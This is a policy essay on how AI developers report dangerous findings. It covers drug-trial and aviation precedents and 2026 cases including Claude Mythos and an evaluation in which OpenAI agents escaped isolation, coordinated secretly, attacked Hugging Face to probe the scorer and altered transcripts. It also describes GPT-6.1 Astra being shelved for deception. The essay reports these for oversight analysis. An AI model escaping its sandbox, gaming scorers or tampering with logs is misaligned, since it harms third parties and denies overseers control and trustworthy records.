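It also supports voluntary reporting in one respect. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is that it would suffer from the accident too, it will warn only when the warning does more good than harm, so its warnings reduce the risk. This holds only when there are no outside rewards, which for Ding include publicity. It also doesn't solve the problem of laboratories withholding warnings.

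Liability can encourage or discourage disclosure. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell say such a firm may want to disclose even bad findings, because customers who know of a risk can take precautions that reduce the harm. In their model, a firm that pays only if it was negligent has no such motive, because it takes the required care and expects to pay nothing. Strict liability may work less well for catastrophes, since a company can't pay out more than it has.

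The report may also become evidence against the company. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, or legal protections for those who report, so that risks would surface early enough for someone to act. This protection would need to cover only the act of reporting, because covering the underlying harm too would remove much of the company's reason to prevent it.

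Another approach is to penalise silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled firms that risk a lawsuit if they hide unfavourable information from investors. The threat led firms to volunteer less of their good news, but Marinovic and Varas concluded that a stricter legal environment could still be an efficient way to get information out. For AI, a court would have to establish what the company had known, which again depends on records of its tests.

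A developer that sells to government has another reason to be cautious about reporting bad test results, because the government it warns may also be its customer and can respond by buying less or restricting the product.

### Drug trials and the difference enforcement makes

The best evidence on how firms behave comes from medicine, where researchers can sometimes compare what a company published with what it had to tell a regulator. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) made this comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The researchers started with the FDA's reviews of the trials and searched the medical literature for matching articles.

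The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug worked better than a placebo, and 37 of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were not published, 11 were published in a form that the researchers thought conveyed a positive result, and only 3 were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94 percent) looked positive, while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 trials (51 percent) positive. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full data did.

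The researchers could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the articles, journals had rejected them, or both. A later analysis, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, found that only nine of the 74 trials were wholly unpublished. Another 23 had no article of their own but appeared in papers that combined several trials, and most of these papers addressed a question other than whether the drug worked better than a placebo. Readers would have had trouble finding the negative results in these papers.

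The companies had given all of these results to the FDA. They had to report every mid-stage and late-stage trial to get a drug approved, as Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain in an update. So firms that were willing to leave doctors with a misleading picture, or at least did little to correct it, still reported bad results to an agency that could refuse to approve their drugs.

The update covered 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. By then, researchers had to register trials publicly, and a 2007 law required many of them to report results. The share of negative trials reported accurately in journals had risen from 11 percent to 47 percent, though the second figure is only 7 of 15 trials, and the study can't show that the new rules caused the improvement. Selective publication also persisted. For one of the four drugs, vilazodone, both positive trials appeared in journals,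 but none of the five negative ones did.

Registration addresses Dye's problem because once a trial is on a public register, outsiders know that a result should exist and can ask for it. AI developers have no equivalent register of dangerous-capability evaluations. Ding suggests a confidential version, in which companies would have to file logs of their evaluations with an oversight body or outside evaluator. That body or evaluator could compare the logs with the warnings the companies chose to publish.

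A legal duty can also achieve little if nobody enforces it. The 2007 law gave the organisations responsible for many trials one year to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) identified 4,209 trials that were due to report by September 2019. Only 1,722 (40.9 percent) had reported on time, and 63.8 percent had reported at all. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, which the researchers estimated could have brought in over $4 billion. They found no record that the FDA had ever imposed such a fine. An FDA official told them the agency's goal was voluntary compliance.

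Much of the failure to report on time was probably due to neglect, or to a lack of staff whose job was to file results, rather than to a wish to hide bad ones. Companies were more likely to report on time than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and trials sponsored by the US government had the lowest rate, at 31.4 percent. Organisations with many trials did far better than those with few. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because the companies concerned are few and rich, and could easily afford staff to report their results.

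Modest enforcement has since begun. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency wrote to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 about trial results they had failed to post.

The FDA was responsible for enforcing both duties. Companies handed over their results when they needed approval, but many sponsors ignored the deadline when missing it had no consequences for them. Honest reporting is harder to secure in AI than in medicine. A drug trial follows a written plan with a main outcome chosen in advance, involves hospitals and patients who know that it happened, and ends on a definite date. An AI developer can run an evaluation in an afternoon, change the prompts and run it again without anyone outside the company finding out.

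### Chemical studies and aviation reports

American chemical companies left many studies unreported despite a legal duty to disclose them, until the regulator offered limited penalties for coming forward. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) promptly when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. In 1991 the EPA offered an audit programme in which companies would search their files and pay a set penalty for each overdue study they handed over, up to a ceiling. Companies turned in thousands of studies.

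The programme worked because the studies already existed, companies knew in advance the most they would have to pay if they came forward, and those that stayed out risked larger penalties. It also showed how badly the reporting duty had worked on its own. Some of the missing reports may have resulted from real disagreement about what counted as a substantial risk, and vague definitions of dangerous capabilities could easily cause the same problem.

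An amnesty of this kind would be less useful for AI. A chemical study disclosed many years late can still protect people if factories still use the chemical. But within a year or two of a developer finding a dangerous ability in its model, other developers will probably have models with the same ability, and defenders will probably have learned of it without the report.

Aviation is the most successful example of voluntary reporting. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems, including their own mistakes. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though not for accidents or crimes. People file many reports because doing so takes little effort and may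 protect them, and because NASA cannot punish them.

The system depends on features that AI developers mostly lack. Its reporters are individuals describing mistakes that thousands of others might also have made, so removing their names hides who they are. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed account of a new capability would often identify the developer even without its name. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign also gives nothing away to a competitor. And because reporting is voluntary, NASA's data can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is, or how many people saw it and didn't report it.

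## What happened when AI developers reported dangerous findings?

In two cases in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave defenders an early and apparently accurate warning. In two others, both at OpenAI, the public first learned of the problem from someone else, the victim of an attack in one case and a newspaper in the other. This roughly fits the economic theory, because the companies were quicker to report what their models could do than their own failures to control them. But there are exceptions, and four cases are too few to show whether the theory is right.

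### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, it said that many of its partners, including some software companies, had already been using the model for several weeks to look for flaws. Anthropic was also discussing the model's hacking abilities with US officials. A draft announcement had leaked in late March, so the public learned of the model somewhat earlier than Anthropic intended.

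Anthropic publicly described three of the flaws after the software's maintainers had fixed them. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. The third was a group of flaws in the Linux kernel that together let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

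For many of the unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document, from which nobody can recover the text. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text already existed in April. This partly solves the problem of proving a finding without revealing it. A hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, but if a company never published the matching documents, anyone could see that its hashes remained unexplained.

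Outsiders could therefore check a handful of flaws immediately but would have to wait for the rest, nearly all of which were still unrepaired. Anthropic promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose.

Along with the warning, Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model through Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for defenders, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In October, it introduced three levels of access for qualifying security professionals, which also covered newer models, and moved existing Glasswing members into one of those levels.

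Anthropic said in the model's system card that its safety framework had not required it to withhold the model from general release. The company deserves credit for doing more than its own rules required. But the most important precaution in the case was therefore voluntary, and another company with the same framework could have released the model to everyone without breaking its promises.

Anthropic was more willing to admit weaknesses in its own safety practices than the theory predicts. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the announcement, describes errors the company found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. Anthropic did not think these errors posed a significant risk with this model, but it said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable ones. Three days later, it corrected the report to make clear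 that staff had stress-tested one key component of a monitoring system, not the whole system. The public version omits some text, and critics have disputed the timing of the company's discussion of the risks.

### Was the Mythos warning publicity?

The announcement was good advertising. Anthropic reported that the model had the highest scores yet on a range of programming tests, and Glasswing members who used up their free credit would pay for any further use. OpenAI's chief executive complained of fear-based marketing, and others were sceptical too. For defenders, though, it is more useful to ask whether the claims were true.

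The UK's AI Security Institute had early access to Mythos and had been running the same kinds of hacking test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms, according to *That Mythos moment*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute published its results within about a week.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Its results were still improving when it reached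 the institute's computing limit, so these figures are probably too low.

The model failed a second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the office-network part. Neither simulated network had defenders who might notice an attack and respond, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems.

In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought the institute's results supported Anthropic's claims. The journalist Tom Quinn stressed the uncertainty about well-defended systems and wrote that the question was still open. Both had a point, because the institute had confirmed a large improvement in hacking ability but had not tested the claim about thousands of flaws in real software. The better evidence for that claim is that maintainers accepted and fixed the flaws Anthropic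 had named.

Later tests weakened the sceptical view. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May a newer version of the model completed the company-network attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

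The warning was therefore largely accurate, and an accurate warning helps defenders even if the company has selfish reasons for publishing it. The result for GPT-5.5 also supports Anthropic's prediction that other developers would soon reach similar abilities.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, told the public in July that an AI system had broken into its computers. OpenAI had not yet realised that its own models were responsible.

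OpenAI had been running a difficult hacking evaluation on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more persistent model meant only for internal research. As is usual in such tests, it had reduced the models' refusals and left out the filters it uses on public services. The test ran many agents, which are copies of a model that each work through a task on their own. They were supposed to stay isolated from one another and from the internet, but some of them found ways to communicate, got online and attacked Hugging Face, causing the kind of harm that dangerous-capability evaluations are supposed to prevent.

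OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | Security staff began dealing with an outage that agents had caused, but their leaders did not know about the message board or its importance |
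| July 8 | Testing had resumed, and agents had set up a new message board |
| July 11 | Agents were running commands on Hugging Face's computers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 19–20 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and to connect its own agents with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR published separate reports |

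OpenAI announced its responsibility within about a day of understanding what had happened. The failure came earlier, when people in the company saw warning signs but the information did not reach those who could have acted on it. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. It also found that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

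A promise to report dangerous findings does little good in such a case, because nobody with the authority to report them knows about them. Hugging Face detected this attack itself. A victim with weaker security might have had to wait for OpenAI's alert, which came eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's computers.

The first public account gave few details. OpenAI (2026) said on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that within days other AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete. On July 28 it added that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services,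 but that it had found nothing else as serious as the attack on Hugging Face.

### What METR's investigation added

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

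The investigators also changed the explanation of the attack, finding that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked rather than to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI likewise reported in August that many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct answer. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have removed the agents' reason for breaking in.

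Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, the test included 898 tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Any developer that runs similar tests can use this information, whether or not its models have misbehaved yet.

The investigation had considerable limits. METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, but it could not question the model that had played the largest part, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

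OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR said so. METR took no payment, though it used an estimated $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and said this had affected some of its drafting and editing judgments.

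Readers on the forum LessWrong objected to these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One complained that the investigation left out the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own network. Another argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation can edit it and refuse access next time.

These criticisms are fair, but the investigation was still worthwhile. METR's account of the agents' motive differed from the one OpenAI had given in July, so it did not just repeat the company's story. The greater problem was that the investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident, the subject on which the company had the most to lose. The public knows about the missed signs in May only because OpenAI chose to admit them.

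In response to its findings, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and at the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also reported the flaws to the maker of the software the agents had exploited, and required closer monitoring of later tests. California has since sued the company over the attack.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

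In the cryptography case, the developers told the US government first and gave the public few details. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the new US "post-quantum" standards for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

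The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They also withheld the exact dates of the discoveries, so the public cannot check the companies' claim to have reported them promptly.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that outsiders could easily check the HAWK result because anyone could run the code, and the attack took only hours on a weaker version of HAWK. The AES result needed more expert attention because it was a theoretical saving in computation that nobody could demonstrate by running the attack.

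In December outsiders had nothing comparable to test. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies' own behaviour is further evidence. Both brought forward their own move to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is expensive and so unlikely to be just for appearances.

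This arrangement partly reconciles secrecy with verification. A government agency examines the evidence in private and then vouches for it in public, without telling attackers where to look. This does little to reassure people who distrust the agency, but confirmation from a second country carries more weight.

Secrecy probably harmed defenders less here than it would have with ordinary software flaws, which a maintainer has to locate before repairing. An organisation can move to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones, though without those details it will have difficulty deciding which of its systems to move first.

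The public warnings, however, were badly coordinated. On November 30, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some of the post-quantum standards. Outside cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and it was unrelated to the secret findings. Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the secret discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts had trouble judging the danger and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. The joint statement of December 5 was partly an attempt to clear up this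 confusion.

### Should the research have stopped?

The government may have responded to the private warning by trying to slow the research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, relays a New York Times report that the agency had asked both companies to halt this work some weeks earlier. The agency reportedly wanted them to limit any further research to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. The NSA disputed the reports on December 8, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, so exactly what it asked for remains unclear.

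If the original report is right, a company that reports a dangerous discovery may lose some of its freedom to continue the research that produced it. The economic models mostly leave out this drawback, which could make other companies more hesitant to report. The NSA also has mixed interests. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it may sometimes want a weakness to stay secret for longer than other defenders would.

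Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, favoured careful disclosure but thought it wrong to slow legitimate research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a system after many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so halting these attempts would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she did not think the recent findings showed that today's encryption was failing, but she urged organisations to prepare faster.

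Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which gives her argument some support, and a third developer may well be close behind. Her argument is strong against an open-ended halt, during which American defenders would learn nothing while others continued. It is weaker against a brief pause to move the most important systems, or against tight limits on who may see the results, which are compatible with the careful disclosure she recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her article in their statement, have an obvious interest in being allowed to continue, but that doesn't make her wrong.

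### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The public learned through the press that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had failed safety tests. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters relayed the story in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

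Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed that a model called Astra had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company thus announced an impressive and dangerous ability itself, while a newspaper broke the news of a model the company could not control well enough. Economic theory would predict this difference, although there is also a more innocent explanation.

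Because OpenAI did not release the model, it had no system card to publish and no routine occasion to report what went wrong. The worst results are the most likely to stop a release, so a reporting system built around releases will tend to miss them.

OpenAI was probably right to cancel the release, and its decision shows that internal tests can stop a release even when the company has commercial reasons to proceed. The cancellation mattered more to users than an announcement would have. A report would have been more useful to other developers, whose training methods may be producing the same faults. A government would also want to know whether staff were still using the model internally.

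### The findings that nobody hears about

All four cases became public, which makes them a poor guide to how often developers disclose dangerous findings. If a company finds a danger and says nothing, the case will be missing from this list unless someone leaks it or a victim notices. It is impossible to tell from these four cases whether developers made five serious findings in 2026 or fifty.

Researchers used the FDA's records to measure how selectively companies published drug trials, but nobody holds similar records for AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Such a log would help, but it would cover misbehaviour, not every worrying test result, and its completeness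 would depend on the companies.

Some of the missing cases may be successes. A developer might tell a government about a danger in confidence, and defenders might deal with it without the public ever hearing about it. The cryptography findings were in this position for some time before December. Leaks and accidents, however, attract attention because something has gone wrong. So the known cases could make developers look better or worse than they are, and there is no good way to tell which.

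The known cases are also unusual in that they involve only two companies, both American and under close public scrutiny. Three of the four concern computer security, where a victim can detect an attack, a maintainer can confirm a flaw and an agency can check a mathematical result. None concerns biological weapons, where outsiders would have far more trouble noticing that a company had withheld a finding. The cases show that a developer can find a danger, report it and give defenders a real advantage, but they don't show how often developers do this, especially where withholding would be hardest to detect.

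## How complete are developers' reports?

The largest American developers publish fairly detailed reports on the models they release, while several other companies publish almost nothing about dangerous capabilities. Even the detailed reports leave gaps, especially about models that staff use before public release. Reviews comparing many companies show typical reporting better than a few famous cases do, although reviewers mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

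### What companies promise to report

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0 percent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 percent if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

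The median overall score was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54 percent. The researchers deliberately chose a standard that a young industry would struggle to meet, so the differences between companies are more informative than the low totals.

Two criteria directly concern self-disclosure. To get full marks on the first, sharing test results, a company must promise to alert the authorities promptly when a model crosses a threshold, and must publish all its assessments. The second covers what the company will tell governments and other developers, and how firmly it commits to sharing that information.

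| Company | Overall score | Sharing test results | Informing governments and other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24% | 25% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% | 50% |
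| Magic | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 50% | 25% |

Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's usual standard. OpenAI promised to publish results for major releases, but not to alert anyone if a model reached its "Critical" threshold. Companies can disclose more or less than their frameworks require. OpenAI announced in 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, while xAI released a model without the results it had promised.

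The scores also can't show whether a promise is any good. A company could set its thresholds too high to catch a dangerous model and still get credit for having them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The ranking also depends on which documents the reviewers count. Meta finished one point above Google DeepMind in this ranking, while AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

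The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 framework, but in February 2026 the company replaced it with a version that no longer commits it to pause unilaterally. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), a panel of reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. These changes make disclosure less useful, because outsiders may learn that a model has crossed a threshold without knowing what the company will do about it.

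### What the reports contain

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, including system cards and, from five of them, survey answers. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators.

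Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the area covering testing for dangers, the top three each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, and the other four failed.

The institute also summarised what each company had published about testing its main model. The table shows which dangers those reports covered.

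| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | Automated AI research | Deception or misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
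| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, not presented as a safety test | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | No | No |

A "yes" means only that the report describes some kind of test. In cybersecurity, xAI gave results on two public benchmarks and compared them with other models' scores. OpenAI reported on hacking puzzles, 15 simulated networks and a search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. Three outside organisations also ran their own tests.

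The better reports have gaps too. None of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its model in the index, although such trials give some of the most direct evidence of whether a model helps a novice. Anthropic had run two with its previous model, Opus 4.6. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro refers readers to a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro for many testing details.

Some conclusions would be hard for an outsider to check even with a full report. Anthropic's judgment that Opus 4.7 could not replace its senior researchers came partly from the official responsible for its safety framework, who had talked to staff and watched how they worked. Those conversations and observations may well be better evidence than a benchmark, but nobody outside the company can repeat them.

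The Future of Life Institute acknowledges it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume official reports are true. It also has trouble distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that tells outsiders little. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so its grades for companies are averages of informed opinion. They are probably a better guide to how much a company discloses than to how safe its models are.

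### Scores with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report test results both with a model's safeguards on and with them off, because either result can mislead on its own. Tests with safeguards on measure what people can get from the model through its normal service, while tests with them off measure what people could get if they defeated the safeguards, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), by retraining the model or by stealing its weights.

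Suppose testers ask three models the same 100 questions about making a biological weapon and count the useful answers. Suppose somebody later finds a jailbreak that gets the models to give half of the answers their safeguards had blocked.

| Model | Safeguards on | Safeguards off | After the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 80 | 42 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 |

With safeguards on, models A and B both give few useful answers, A because it knows little and B because it refuses. If the developers publish only these results, the two models look equally safe. After the jailbreak, A is still nearly useless to an attacker, while B gives 42 useful answers. Anyone who steals B's weights can get all 80.

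If the developers publish only the results with safeguards off, B and C look equally dangerous, even though anyone with an account can already get 60 useful answers from C. A company might reasonably offer B through a closely guarded service, but it shouldn't publish its weights. C isn't fit for either kind of release.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025, they found that companies rarely gave results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both in detail for its o1 model. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with safeguards on, even though customers could retrain two versions of it on any data they liked. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often it still refused, and did not report results with safeguards on. Meta published one sentence about Llama 3.1's biological, chemical and nuclear risks,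 stating that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". It didn't say which version it had tested.

Meta's reporting has improved a great deal since then. For Muse Spark, it reported that the model met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemistry and biology without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". Publishing both results lets readers see that the model's safety depends on safeguards that somebody might break. If Meta had published only the second, readers might have concluded that the model knew little about biological weapons.

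Publishing a high score from a test run with safeguards off could show thieves which model is worth stealing. Bowen and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which companies could tell the public only whether a model had crossed a threshold, as long as they gave governments the detailed results.

### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its system card about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental, but that label did not reduce the danger, since people could already use the model. In September, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported that civil-society groups thought Google DeepMind was breaking its voluntary commitments in how it released new models. Google was still sharing models with government testing bodies in the US and UK, so officials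 may have known more than the public.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all, although it had promised to share its test results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the results did not appear until August. In the same month xAI published the final version of its safety framework, without the specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft. Grok 4's hacking results exceeded the draft's thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. There may have been a good reason for the change, but xAI didn't publish one.

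By June 2026, Google's reporting had improved more than xAI's. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro covered all five dangers in the institute's comparison and described the changes Google had made to the model after its last round of safety tests. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 did not assign the model a risk level, and for the first time, the company did not answer the institute's survey.

Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Under the framework in force in early 2026, the company had to publish a discussion of a new model's risks in either of two situations:

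- when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. Some outside partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time the company published its discussion of the risks on April 7. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that giving these partners access was already a public deployment, which would make the discussion late. One commenter replied that "public" naturally means available to ordinary people, and Mythos wasn't. Another pointed out that Anthropic had cited the rule on public deployment in its system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion.

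The author thought the 30-day rule was less clear. Anthropic described the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was a significant increase. The 30 days also began only when Anthropic determined that the rule applied, so publishing on April 7 was on time if the company made that decision after March 8 or never made it. The framework set no deadline for that decision.

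The post includes a guess at how Anthropic would defend itself, but no reply from the company. It does quote Anthropic's admission that it didn't know how much risk the model posed when staff began using it. The delay probably did little harm, since software companies were already using the model to find flaws. But Anthropic set the deadline, decided when the period before it began and interpreted its terms, so outsiders can't say with confidence whether the company met it.

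### Models in use before release

Mythos was in use inside Anthropic for six weeks before the public announcement. A model can do harm during such a period, for instance by sabotaging safety research or writing weaknesses into the company's software, and thieves can steal it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, an April 2026 paper, proposes that companies should answer questions such as these:

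- How well does the model do on tests of AI research, and is it much more capable than public models at anything dangerous, such as hacking?
- What work does it do, how long does it run without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?
- How does the company monitor it, and have staff tried to make it deceive the monitors?
- Which uses does the company forbid, roughly how many employees have access, and what will the company do if the model behaves worryingly?

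The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, including models the public can also use. This seems right, because a model that answers customers' questions poses a different risk when it helps train its successor.

Companies have reasonable objections to reporting publicly. Figures on how much computing power they use internally could reveal their research plans and prompt rivals to speed up. The paper therefore suggests publishing only summaries and giving the details to regulators or other trusted outsiders. It also proposes that companies report test scores after each major update to an internal model or every 90 days, whichever comes first. It concedes that regulators might still dislike what they learn, which would be a drawback for the company, but bringing such problems to regulators' attention is a large part of the purpose of reporting.

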